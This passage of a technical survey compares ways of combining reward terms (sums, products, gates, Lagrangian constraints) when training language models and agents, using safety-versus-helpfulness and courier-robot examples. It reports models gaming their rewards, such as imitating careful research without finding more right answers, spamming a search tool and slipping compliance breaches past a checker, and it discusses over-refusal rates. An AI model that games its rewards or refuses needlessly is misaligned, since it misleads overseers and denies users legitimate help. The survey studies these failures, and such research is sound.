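|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | 0.9 | 0 | **0.9** | 0.9 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| General overview, with tips for protecting a car | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | **2.6** | **0.6** |

With a safety weight of 0.2, the detailed instructions score higher than the overview because their extra helpfulness outweighs the violation. The overview scores higher once the weight exceeds 0.3. A weight above 1 would rank every fully safe answer above every answer with s = 0, because h has an upper limit, like the other terms in ToolRLA's reward.

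The sum with a weight of 2 and the product both favour the overview, and both put it 0.5 points ahead of the flat refusal. But the refusal earns 2.1 of a possible 2.6 points under the sum and only 0.1 of 0.6 under the product. This difference matters if the model can't yet write a safe overview reliably. Suppose a share q of its attempts turn into detailed instructions. Trying is better than refusing as long as

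(1 − q) × 2.6 + q × 0.9 > 2.1 under the sum, or q < 29%,

(1 − q) × 0.6 > 0.1 under the product, or q < 83%.

The product therefore gives the model a much stronger incentive to attempt an answer, but it also allows far more violations, a weakness it shares with the CARLA driving score. For requests about biological weapons, nobody would accept an 83% failure rate in exchange for fewer refusals.

Giving credit for indirect helpfulness makes the product stricter. If a well-explained refusal with useful alternatives scores h = 0.5, attempting the overview is worthwhile only when fewer than 17% of attempts go wrong. So how much risk the model should take depends on how highly the helpfulness judge scores a good refusal.

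Under a product, greater helpfulness can also outweigh a minor violation. If the instructions leave out some details and their safety score rises to 0.7, their reward is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, slightly more than the overview's 0.6. With a safety score below 0.6, the instructions could not beat the overview however helpful they were.

### How well safe-completions worked

Yuan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with two models similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and the other with safe-completion training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. Both comparisons used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, and a reasoning model graded four answers to each.

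In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer. Safety stayed about the same on benign and malicious prompts, though it fell slightly on malicious requests for help with illicit acts. On a scale from 1 to 4, the helpfulness of safe answers rose a little on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

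The large helpfulness gain on malicious prompts owes something to the scale. A bare refusal gets 1 point, safety education gets 2 and suitable alternatives get 3, so a model trained to add alternatives will score higher almost by design. Human reviewers give some independent support. They compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy:

| Model | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful than the other model in the pair |
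|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining errors were also less serious. Reviewers rated a third fewer answers as clearly unsafe in the controlled pair, and half as many in the production pair. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, an automated grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. A graded safety score could help explain this, because it rewards a model for making a violation milder even when the model doesn't avoid it.

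These results measure over-refusal only indirectly, through the helpfulness scores on benign prompts. They also don't isolate the effect of multiplication. GPT-5 Thinking differs from o3 in its architecture, data and general ability. The controlled pair holds these constant, but safe-completion training changes both the examples the model imitates and what the reward measures. A sum such as h + 2s might have worked just as well with the same examples and judges.

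### Sums that depend on the request

Other designers have kept the sum and stopped helpfulness from paying for violations in a different way. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, label every training prompt as harmful or benign and give the model these rewards:

- On a harmful prompt, the model earns a fixed reward for refusing.
- On a benign prompt, it loses the same amount for refusing. If it answers, it can earn a bonus for being more helpful than the average of its other attempts at that prompt.

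The model also earns a small reward on every prompt for reasoning about safety in the required format. Helpfulness never counts toward the reward on harmful prompts, so it can't outweigh a violation there.

The label therefore determines which answer earns the most. If the question about car thieves is labelled harmful, only the flat refusal earns the main reward, and the careful overview gets no more than the detailed instructions. If it is labelled benign, the detailed instructions will probably earn the most. The program detects refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", so it doesn't measure how safe an answer is.

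Zhang and colleagues trained three small models and tested how often they wrongly refused harmless prompts from a benchmark called CoCoNot. The rate fell from 11.1% to 8.7% for both models with 3 billion parameters, but rose from 3.7% to 6.9% for the one with 7 billion. All three became much harder to manipulate. On one type of automated attack, the largest model's failure rate dropped from 44.4% to 0.2%. Removing the helpfulness bonus reduced general ability. That experiment shows the effect of the bonus, but doesn't compare adding the reward terms with multiplying them.

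*Self-ReSET* (2026) also uses prompt labels, but with an all-or-nothing reward. An answer to a harmful prompt earns 1 if it is safe, and an answer to a benign prompt earns 1 only if it is safe and not a refusal. On a harmful prompt, the flat refusal and the careful overview both earn 1, so the reward does not steer the model toward the more useful overview.

*SafeSearch* (2025), a method for models that search the web, gives unsafe answers a negative score and scores compliant answers by their helpfulness. The negative score makes risky answers less worthwhile than they are under the product. If detailed instructions score −1 in the car-theft example, attempting the overview is worthwhile only when fewer than 31% of attempts go wrong, compared with 83% under the product. The method also adds a separate reward for safe search queries, because a model can search for something dangerous and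 still write a harmless final answer.

The more recent *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) also uses an additive reward. It trains models to ask clarifying questions about risky requests that combine text and images. The reward adds weighted scores for safety, helpfulness and brevity, and subtracts a penalty for over-refusal. An earlier type of reward discouraged clarifying questions even when they were needed, because each one lowered the efficiency score. The new design gives safety a dominant weight and efficiency a small one.

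### A sum inside two gates

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, combine both operations. Their model can look up safety rules in an external document when it needs them, instead of memorising them. Its reward is

R = P_h × P_f × (R_s + R_c − P_r).

P_h is a factor that cancels the reward if the model invents rules it never looked up, and P_f is a similar factor for the format of the answer. Inside the brackets, R_s rewards safety, R_c rewards answering a harmless but sensitive request, and P_r subtracts 0.4 for each faulty lookup.

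Safety and compliance are therefore still added together. On a harmful prompt, a safe answer earns 1.5. On a sensitive prompt, safety earns 0.5 and compliance earns 1, so a safe refusal gets 0.5, a safe, compliant answer gets 1.5, and a compliant answer containing unsafe material gets 1, twice as much as the refusal. That may be a reasonable way to reduce over-refusal if the prompts really are harmless, but if a harmful prompt is mislabelled as sensitive, an unsafe answer earns more than a refusal.

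Wang and colleagues report the share of harmless prompts that their models refused before and after training:

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.2% → 7.6% | 19.8% → 6.0% | 6.0% → 6.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.2% → 5.6% | 15.1% → 5.2% | 5.1% → 4.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.6% → 7.2% | 15.6% → 7.3% | 5.9% → 5.8% |

Average safety rose from between 66% and 74% to about 99%, so keeping average over-refusal steady is a good result. But over-refusal fell only on OR-Bench-Hard and rose on most of the other benchmarks. The harmless training prompts came from a larger OR-Bench collection, so the models may have learned to recognize that style of prompt better than they learned to tell sensitive prompts from harmful ones in general.

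The method combines several changes. Before reinforcement learning, the models learn to imitate examples of rule lookups. During reinforcement learning, a modified algorithm gives more weight to whichever choice, looking up rules or answering directly, is rarer among the attempts at a prompt. Safety was more than 10 percentage points lower after reinforcement learning with similar rewards but without the lookups or the imitation stage. On the smallest model, average over-refusal fell from 16.3% after imitation to 4.4% after reinforcement learning without reweighting, and to 6.0% with it. The reduction therefore came from the reinforcement learning stage, but no experiment replaces the gates with penalties.

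In one test, Wang and colleagues tried to discourage unnecessary lookups by subtracting 0.1 from the reward whenever the model consulted the rules on a sensitive prompt. In fewer than 50 training steps, the model stopped consulting them on such prompts altogether. The algorithm probably contributed to this, because it compares several answers to the same prompt and divides the differences in reward by their spread. When the answers are otherwise equally good, a difference of 0.1 has as much influence as a difference of 1.

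### Separate rewards and separate policies

A designer can also keep the scores as separate rewards. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) applies one reward to the model's reasoning and a competing safety reward to its final answer. The model can then think through a risky interpretation of a request without losing reward, as long as it ends with a safe answer. The paper reports less over-refusal than with standard safety training. It also finds that the separation matters, since a single reward for the whole response doesn't show which part earned it.

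Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, go further and train a separate policy for each reward. One policy learns to be helpful and another to be harmless, while a third, negative policy learns to produce answers that are unhelpful or harmful. All three share one language model and differ mainly in a short learned prefix that selects the policy.

The policies work together whenever the model writes. A language model gives each possible next word a score, which it converts into a probability. At each step, the method combines the three scores z for a word:

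z = α₁ × z(helpful) + α₂ × z(harmless) − γ × z(negative).

Users can change the weights α₁ and α₂ after training, whereas a new λ would normally require retraining. The negative policy's training signal uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the individual scores and takes a root of the product. The result is low whenever any one score is low, so an answer that fails badly on safety counts as a failure even if it is very helpful.

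Liang and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training on a sum and on a product of the same two rewards. All three versions started from the same model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and used the same prompts. On the main test set, the average scores were:

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | 3.03 | 3.49 |
| Product of rewards | 3.02 | 3.48 |
| Separate policies | 3.17 | 3.65 |

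The first two rows differ only in the combination rule, which made almost no difference. On two further test sets, the scores for the sum and the product again differed by no more than 0.01. Liang and colleagues don't report an over-refusal rate, and a harmlessness score can't replace one, because a needless refusal is harmless.

The training prompts may explain why the two rules performed alike. They came from Alpaca, a collection of mostly everyday instructions, which seldom force a choice between helpfulness and safety. If every likely answer to a prompt is about equally safe, adding the safety score raises all the rewards by about the same amount and multiplying by it scales them by about the same factor, so the most helpful answer earns the highest reward under both rules.

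## Experiments that compare sums with products

OpenAI's safe-completions and the CaRL driving reward both multiply reward terms, but their tests changed too many other things to isolate the effect of multiplying. Several studies from 2026 come closer because they vary how the rewards are combined while keeping most of the training the same.

Few of these studies concern norms. Most combine correctness with a second goal, such as short answers, fast code or sparing use of tools, so they apply to norms only by analogy. The analogy is weakest when the agent fails at its task. A designer can safely ignore the length of a wrong answer, because the answer is useless anyway, but a courier robot should keep out of the occupied zone even if it fails to deliver its parcel.

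### Rewards relative to a group

These studies use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train language models, or a close variant. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, typically 8 or 16. The algorithm turns each answer's reward R into an advantage:

A = (R − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

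This changes what a penalty weight means. Suppose the courier's lift is broken, so it can't deliver anything, and the algorithm compares four attempts at the round:

| Violations | T − λV | Advantage under the sum | T × c^V | Advantage under the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.76 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | +0.76 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −λ | +0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −4λ | −1.68 | 0 | 0 |

The advantages under the sum are the same whether λ is 0.01 or 100, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ. The attempt with one violation gets a slightly positive advantage because the group averages 1.25 violations. Under the product, the robot learns nothing from these attempts. That is right if the second goal is brevity, but if the goal is keeping away from people, the robot should still learn from them.

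Dividing by the standard deviation also limits how strongly a penalty can discourage a violation. If one answer in a group of eight violates a norm and the other seven earn equal, higher rewards, the violating answer's advantage is −√7, or about −2.65, for every λ, which is the lowest advantage possible in a group of eight. Beyond a certain point, raising λ mainly shrinks the differences among the compliant answers, because the algorithm divides them by a larger standard deviation.

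### A factor for length

Language models trained by reinforcement learning tend to write longer and longer answers. Some learned reward models favour long answers, and on mathematical problems extra reasoning can slightly raise the chance of a correct result. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, counter this with Group Relative Reward Rescaling, which multiplies the task reward by

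S = 1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group).

The formula has the same form as CARLA's revised infraction penalty. With α = 0.33, the setting for mathematics and code, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward, and an answer twice that length keeps 60%.

Two propositions explain why they multiply. Let R be the task reward and S a length score, both between 0 and 1, with S higher for shorter answers, and let μ stand for a group average. Before division by the standard deviation, an answer's lead over the group average is

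(R − μ_R) + λ(S − μ_S) under the sum, and

R(S − μ_S) + μ_S(R − μ_R) − Cov(R, S) under the product.

The covariance Cov(R, S) is the same for every answer in the group, so it doesn't affect their order. Under the sum, the length term S − μ_S always has weight λ, so if all the answers are equally bad, training favours some over others on length alone. Under the product, the weight on the length term is R, so brevity counts nine times as much for an answer with a task reward of 0.9 as for one with 0.1.

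The product doesn't remove this effect when every answer in a group succeeds. R is then 1 for every answer, so length alone again determines the advantages. Any correct answer longer than the average receives a negative advantage, however small α is. Li, Lou and colleagues therefore leave out groups in which every answer earns the maximum task reward.

### When a product is the same as a gate

Other designers had kept the sum but applied the length penalty only to correct answers. Li, Lou and colleagues prove that for a task reward of 0 or 1, this gives the same result as multiplying. If P is the penalty, a negative number, and λ is its weight, this gated sum is 0 for a wrong answer and 1 + λP for a correct one. Multiplying the task reward by S = 1 + λP gives the same two values.

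For a pass-or-fail task, then, the important choice is whether the second term still counts when the agent fails. If it shouldn't, the designer can write the reward as either a product or a gated sum.

The equivalence does not hold for graded rewards, because a gate then needs a threshold for success. Li, Lou and colleagues trained a chat model with several thresholds. Each one led to lower task rewards than plain GRPO and shorter answers than the original model's, while the smooth product matched plain GRPO's task reward.

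### What happened in training

In the direct comparison, ordinary sums failed at every λ that Li, Lou and colleagues tried. Answers quickly became shorter and task reward fell, whereas task reward kept rising with the product. Training collapsed when they tried a length penalty from an earlier model, Kimi k1.5. That penalty never rewards a wrong answer for being short, but it lowers the reward for long wrong answers, so when every answer in a group is wrong, the short ones still score higher.

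A gate was not enough for another rival method, where the way length was measured did more harm than any choice between adding and multiplying. The method penalises length only in correct answers, which makes it equivalent to a product. At two penalty strengths, it scored 76.0 and 60.5 on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, compared with 87.2 for plain GRPO and 88.7 for the new method. Li, Lou and colleagues blame its measure of length, which is the number of standard deviations from the group average. On easy problems the answers have nearly equal lengths, so a few extra words count as a large deviation, and the model learns to skip necessary steps.

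The main results compare the product with plain GRPO, which has no length term. For a model with 7 billion parameters, they were as follows, with length in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write:

| Test | Score, plain GRPO | Tokens | Score, with length factor | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 57.1 | 11,079 | 60.1 | 7,923 |
| AIME25 (competition mathematics) | 44.7 | 12,540 | 46.9 | 8,582 |
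| MATH500 (mathematics) | 92.1 | 5,006 | 94.0 | 1,764 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 42.4 | 10,956 | 41.6 | 7,504 |
| MultiPL-E (programming) | 71.1 | 4,794 | 70.9 | 2,127 |

The factor made answers much shorter with little or no loss of accuracy. Li, Lou and colleagues suggest that the mathematics scores rose because shorter answers concentrate the learning signal on the steps that matter. Not every score rose, even in mathematics. On AMC23, another competition set, a smaller model scored 81.6 with the factor and 81.9 without it. A published model from a rival project that penalises overlong answers scored 82.1 with about 40% fewer tokens, though its training differed in other ways.

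Too strong a factor (α = 1) also did harm, because answers became much shorter but the model improved less over its starting point. Chat training used an α of only 0.00133, which takes about 0.1% off the reward of an average-length answer. This still kept one model's answers on a chat benchmark to 1,178 tokens, compared with 2,343 under plain GRPO. Presumably such a small reduction had this effect because the answers in a group often earned similar rewards, and the algorithm magnified the small differences between them.

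Li, Lou and colleagues set α to the largest value at which a top-scoring answer of average length almost never received a negative advantage. This protects task performance from the length rule. The designer of a norm would also want to check that answers that violate the norm almost never receive a positive advantage.

### Multiplying the parts of a tool call

*ToolRLA*, the reward scheme for agents that call software tools, includes a direct test. The agent assists financial advisers. Its correctness score multiplies three parts: whether every tool it names exists, what share of the required tools it calls, and how accurate its parameters are. The comparison started each version from the same model and changed only the reward:

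| Correctness reward | Tool errors | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| One signal for success or failure | 21% | 82% |
| Sum of the parts | 22% | 80% |
| Product of the parts | 15% | 88% |

When the reward was a sum, the agent learned to make up for choosing the wrong tool by providing well-formed parameters. The detailed sum did slightly worse than the crude success signal, so extra detail helped only when the agent couldn't offset a low score on one part with a high score on another.

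The fixed penalty of 10 for a compliance violation, such as promising a yield, is the part of the reward that resembles a norm, and it is still additive. A penalty of 5 was too small, even though it exceeds everything else an answer can earn. A penalty of 20 worked no better than 10.

The paper doesn't explain this, but two features of the training might. First, the agent chooses between styles of answer that carry different risks of a violation, and a style that gains 0.3 points but triggers the penalty one time in twenty is worthwhile whenever the penalty λ is below 6. Second, the training compared eight attempts at a time, so a penalty of 20 may have added little because a lone violator's advantage would already have been close to its limit of −2.65 with a smaller penalty.

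Removing the compliance penalty left tool errors at 15% but increased violations. Even with the penalty, the agent made subtler breaches that the automatic checker missed, such as speculating about a client's state of mind. Further training on compliance officers' judgements corrected many of these, and the finished system violated the rules in 0.8% of test cases. All these figures come from one unaffiliated author, who used a private benchmark of 500 queries that other researchers can't rerun.

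### Rewarding good conduct only after success

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes an additive reward that failed more slowly. A model with 4 billion parameters learned to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. Its reward added a correctness score (F1, which measures overlap with the reference answer) to a bonus for basing the answer on the retrieved text, then subtracted penalties for excessive searching, repeated queries and malformed tool calls.

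Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training reward rose to about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The model had learned to imitate careful research without finding more right answers. Around step 1,300, training collapsed and the model produced very long outputs. Doubling the length limit only delayed the next collapse.

Verma's remedy was to scale everything except correctness by a gate:

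reward = F1 + g × (bonus − penalties), with g = F1 × σ(F1).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The gate g is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. Unlike a strict gate, g rises gradually with F1, so a nearly correct answer also earns some reward for good conduct.

This stopped the model from collecting bonuses for wrong answers, but it also removed the penalties for those answers. A wrong answer after fifty searches scores the same as a wrong answer after one. That is acceptable when the penalty only discourages wasted searches, but not when it protects someone from harm. A designer could avoid the problem by gating only the bonus, so that the penalties always apply.

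The sum did better in later tests. In runs that changed one feature at a time, training with the ungated sum did not collapse, though its results were worse and declined. A gate with a constant weight did worst, below the plain sum. Training with a reward for correctness alone collapsed after about 600 steps, and the model spammed the search tool. Verma concludes that the gate improves the quality of training but that the additional terms prevent collapse, because they still provide a learning signal when progress on correctness stalls.

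The measurements are also unreliable. Two evaluations of the same later model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma does not resolve the discrepancy. This 7.7-point gap is larger than the fall in accuracy that revealed the original problem.

### Correct code and fast code

The most systematic comparison comes from Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs that are both correct and fast, and ranked each program's speed against human solutions to the same problem. These are the shares of programs that met each standard after 10,000 training steps:

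| Reward | Correct | Correct and in the fastest 50% | Correct and in the fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| One gate: full reward only if correct and fast | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |
| Two gates: some reward if correct, more if also fast | 47.6% | 29.8% | 17.8% |
| Correctness gate, then a continuous score for speed | 47.6% | 24.3% | 12.7% |
| Sum of correctness and speed | 35.8% | 25.4% | 15.1% |
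| Speed only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the reward terms were added, a fast but wrong program still earned some reward, and correctness fell by about 11 points. With speed as the only goal, the model stopped producing correct programs.

The sum did better on some measures of speed. It produced more fast programs than the continuous score did, and 71% of its correct programs were in the fastest half, compared with 68% for the single gate. A second setting measured speed by whether a program finished selected tests within a time limit. There, the sum put 13.7% of programs in the fastest 30%, compared with 10.6% for a version with two gates and several reward levels. Correctness was lower with the sum, at 39.1% compared with 46.6%, but a designer who could discard wrong programs afterwards might accept that.

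Chambon and colleagues subtract the group average but skip GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because it would exaggerate chance differences in running time. The sum's loss of correctness therefore doesn't depend on that division, since a sum gives partial reward for failure with or without it.

Chambon and colleagues also found that coarse rewards worked better than smooth ones, whereas Li, Lou and colleagues found the opposite for length. Noise is a likely reason for the difference. A program can count the tokens in an answer exactly, but the same code takes a different time on each run, and Chambon and colleagues think coarse levels filter out some of this variation. A language model's verdict on whether an answer complies with a norm is probably noisy too, which is an argument for scoring it in a few broad levels.

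### A product with limited factors

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, multiply several measures of how well a model reasons, but limit how much most of them can take away. A wrong final answer earns nothing. For a correct one, a judge model labels each step of the reasoning as useful, mechanical, redundant, an unnecessary reversal or an error. The reward is

share of useful steps × ∏(1 − λₖrₖ) × length factor,

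where rₖ is the share of steps with the unwanted label k. The weights λₖ run from 0.05 for mechanical steps to 0.40 for errors.

They argue against both simpler rules. In a sum, a gain in brevity could cancel a loss of quality. In a product without limits, one bad category could reduce the whole reward to zero. But the limits also weaken the penalty for errors. If one step in ten is an error, the error factor is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.96, so the error removes only 4% of the reward, not counting the effect of having a smaller share of useful steps. That may suit a local slip in a proof that ends correctly, but it is a mild penalty for a serious violation.

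The experiments remove parts of the product to see what each contributes. Every version starts from the same partly trained model, which had an average accuracy of 65.9% and used 6,948 tokens per answer:

| Second-stage reward | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full product | 66.4% | 5,815 |
| Without the share of useful steps | 58.8% | 4,281 |
| Without the factors for unwanted steps | 60.9% | 5,328 |
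| Without the length factor | 63.3% | 7,882 |

All three reduced versions lost accuracy, even though each one multiplies its terms and gives zero reward for a wrong answer, so a correctness gate alone isn't enough to maintain accuracy. Without the share of useful steps, the remaining factors give correct solutions more reward when they are short and clean, and the model can learn to be brief even on problems that need longer reasoning. These runs vary the terms in the product but never replace it with a sum, so the case against sums here is supported by argument rather than experiment.

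A gate is also useful only if the model sometimes succeeds. Liu and colleagues therefore begin with a different, first-stage reward that breaks hard problems into sub-questions. The model gets credit for each sub-answer only if all the earlier ones are correct. With four sub-questions, each correct step adds 0.125, and a correct final answer after all four adds another 0.5. If the model gets the second sub-question wrong, it gets nothing for the third and fourth. Liu and colleagues found that this stopping rule contributed more than any other part of the first-stage reward. Using both stages' rewards together from the start gave an accuracy of only 61.0%.

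### Normalising each reward before adding

Sums have also matched or beaten products in other studies. CaRL's best nuPlan score came from a partly additive reward, and Liang and colleagues found almost no difference between a sum and a product of helpfulness and harmlessness. Some of the trouble with sums under GRPO may arise because the algorithm adds the rewards before normalising the total.

*APE* (2026), which presents a system that improves prompts for image generation, points out that different combinations of rewards can produce identical advantages. Suppose a group contains two answers, and one fails on both the task and the norm. If the other succeeds only on the task, the totals are 0 and 1. If it succeeds on both, they are 0 and 2. After normalisation the advantages are −1 and +1 in either case, so meeting the norm as well does not increase the advantage.

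*GDPO* (2026) reverses the order by normalising each reward separately within the group before adding the results. It then rescales the totals across the whole batch. Before that rescaling, the better answer in the example now gets +1 for succeeding on the task alone and +2 for succeeding on both. On a tool-calling task, GDPO did better than GRPO on both correctness and following the required format, and correctness kept improving throughout training. ToolRLA improved a similar agent by replacing a sum with a product. GDPO's result suggests that a better-constructed sum might have achieved some of that improvement, but the two studies used different tasks and rewards.

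Normalising task return and violations separately also gives a sum one of the main advantages of multiplication, because it removes the scale of the task return. If the courier's four policies form a group, B, which takes the long way round, scores higher than C, which crosses once, when the weight on violations exceeds about 1.1. This threshold stays the same if the parcels become ten times as valuable.

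The threshold depends on which attempts are in the group. If half follow B and half follow C, the threshold is 1, whether a crossing gains 3 points or 0.03. The weight no longer measures how much task return a violation is worth, so it can't represent a fixed amount of harm.

Verma tried a similar method, developed separately but with the same initials, and abandoned it after four versions. One was unstable, one ran out of memory, and none beat the single gated reward. Verma attributes this to a search agent's rewards rising and falling together, since a thorough search tends to improve the answer but also uses more resources, so the separate signals partly cancel. In the courier example, they can cancel completely. In a group of Bs and Cs with a weight of exactly 1, C's lead in deliveries offsets B's lead in compliance, so every advantage is zero and the robot learns nothing. This problem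 does not necessarily rule the method out for search, since *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses GDPO to train a search agent.

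## Constraints: a limit on violations instead of a price

A designer who uses a penalty or a compliance factor decides what a violation costs the agent, and learns only after training how many violations the agent commits. A constraint reverses this. The designer decides how many violations are acceptable, and the agent earns as much as it can within that limit:

maximise E[T] subject to E[V] ≤ d.

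The budget d limits the average number of violations per episode. Researchers call a task with such a limit a constrained Markov decision process, and Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name is the classic reference.

### The courier under a limit

Since only the average counts, the robot may pick a policy at random before each round. With the four original policies, its best choices are:

| Limit d | Best choice | Average T | Average V |
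|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B (long way round) | 6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | B in half the rounds, C in the other half | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | C (crosses once) | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | C in two rounds out of three, D in the third | 10 | 2 |
| 4 | D (every shortcut) | 12 | 4 |

In every row, the robot commits as many violations as the limit allows. Any agent will do this as long as violations increase its reward, because a policy that stays below the limit could gain a little more by mixing in a higher-reward policy. Violations up to the limit carry no penalty, and no finite gain can justify exceeding it. A designer who sets d = 1 as a safety margin, hoping for fewer violations in practice, will get one per round.

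Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, saw this in a small grid world. Their agent had to reach a goal, with a limit of 1% on stepping on lava and another on letting its battery run low. During training, both violation rates rose towards their limits.

If the parcels become ten times as valuable, every return in the table becomes ten times as large and the choices stay the same. The designer states d in violations, so it doesn't have to be converted into points. A limit still does not solve the problem of imperfect compliance. If B causes a violation in one round out of ten, the robot must stand still when d = 0, and it can use B in every round only if d is at least 0.1.

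### How training finds the price

The usual training method turns the limit back into a penalty, but one that changes as the agent learns. It uses the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = E[T] − λ(E[V] − d),

in which λ, the Lagrange multiplier, does the work of the penalty weight. While λ stays fixed, λd is a constant and the agent simply maximises E[T − λV]. After each batch of episodes, the program compares the average number of violations, V̄, with the limit and updates the multiplier:

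λ ← max(0, λ + η(V̄ − d)).

The value of λ rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls when the agent stays below it. The step size η sets how fast λ changes.

Suppose d = 0.5, η = 0.1, λ starts at 0, and the robot always finds the best policy for the current λ. The robot begins with D, whose four violations raise λ by 0.35 per update. After three updates λ is 1.05, so the robot switches to C, and λ then rises by only 0.05 per update. About 40 updates later, λ reaches 3. Just above 3, B becomes the best policy, and using it lowers λ. From then on the robot alternates between B and C, so half its rounds contain a violation, as the limit allows. The designer didn't need to know in advance that the right value of λ was 3. With the more valuable parcels, the same procedure would raise λ to 30.

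With a limit of exactly zero, λ can never fall, because V̄ is never negative, so every accidental violation during exploration permanently raises the penalty.

Real agents also need time to relearn after λ changes. In an experiment in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), λ passed its threshold at about the 382,000th round, but the agent changed its behaviour only at about the 390,000th, and λ kept rising in the meantime. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) traces violations during training to this kind of overshoot and oscillation. The plain update only accumulates past excess, so the paper adds one term for the present excess and another for how fast it is changing, as engineers do in thermostats and cruise control. Oscillation is still a problem, and *Enhance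 the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a further controller to damp it.

### The right price may not pick out the right policy

With the right λ, replacing the limit with a penalty can leave the optimal value unchanged. For any λ ≥ 0, let g(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian that a policy can reach. It is never below the best return within the limit, because subtracting λ(E[V] − d) never lowers the value of a policy that respects the limit. The lowest value of g over all λ ≥ 0 is therefore the tightest of these upper bounds on that return, and the difference between the two is the duality gap. Nonconvex problems often have a gap, and reinforcement learning is not convex in the policy. However, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero if rewards are bounded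 and some policy stays strictly below the limit.

For the courier with d = 0.5, the Lagrangian is 6 + 0.5λ under B, 9 − 0.5λ under C and 12 − 3.5λ under D. The largest of the three is lowest at λ = 3, where B and C both give 7.5, the same as the return of the even mix.

The proof depends on mixing policies. Any two policies can be combined into a third whose average return and average violations are a weighted average of theirs, with any weights, so the best return is a concave function of the limit. If the robot had to follow a single one of its four policies in every round, its best return within d = 0.5 would be B's 6 points. The bound would still be 7.5, leaving a gap of 1.5. A gap can also appear when the designer is unsure of the environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in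 which the agent faces a range of possible transition probabilities, and the gap closes only when the range shrinks to a single value.

A zero gap means that the two problems have the same best value, but their best policies can still differ. At λ = 3, B, C and every mixture of them score the same, so a robot trained with the correct fixed penalty may cross the zone in every round. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post by Csaba Szepesvári, compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays at random, every strategy breaks even, but only random play leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. The Lagrangian method has the same weakness. Its average behaviour meets the limit, but if an engineer stops the run and keeps the latest policy, that policy could be B or C.

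Calvo-Fullana and colleagues built a simple task that no fixed weighting solves. An agent moves between a base and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region, and otherwise as much as possible at the base. From the base it has to go to a region, and from a region it can stay or return. Tossing a coin at each step solves the task, since the agent then divides its time equally among the three places. Now suppose that a step at the base earns 1 point and that steps in the regions earn λ₁ and λ₂:

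- If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the base every second step and has too little time left for the regions.
- If the larger weight is above 1, the agent stays in that region for good.
- If both weights equal 1, every policy earns the same, so the reward gives no guidance.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by continuing to update the multipliers after training. The agent learns what to do for any λ. In operation, the multiplier for a region grows while the agent is behind on its visits there, so the multiplier keeps track of the shortfall. The researchers prove that the long-run averages then meet every requirement with probability one. In a larger test with four regions, all 100 runs met their requirements. A courier built this way would keep switching between B and C, crossing in about half its rounds.

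### When the robot may not mix

Szepesvári notes that randomised decisions are hard to justify in applications such as driving, where people expect an explanation for each decision. Ruling out randomisation makes the problem much harder. Even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it efficiently in all large cases.

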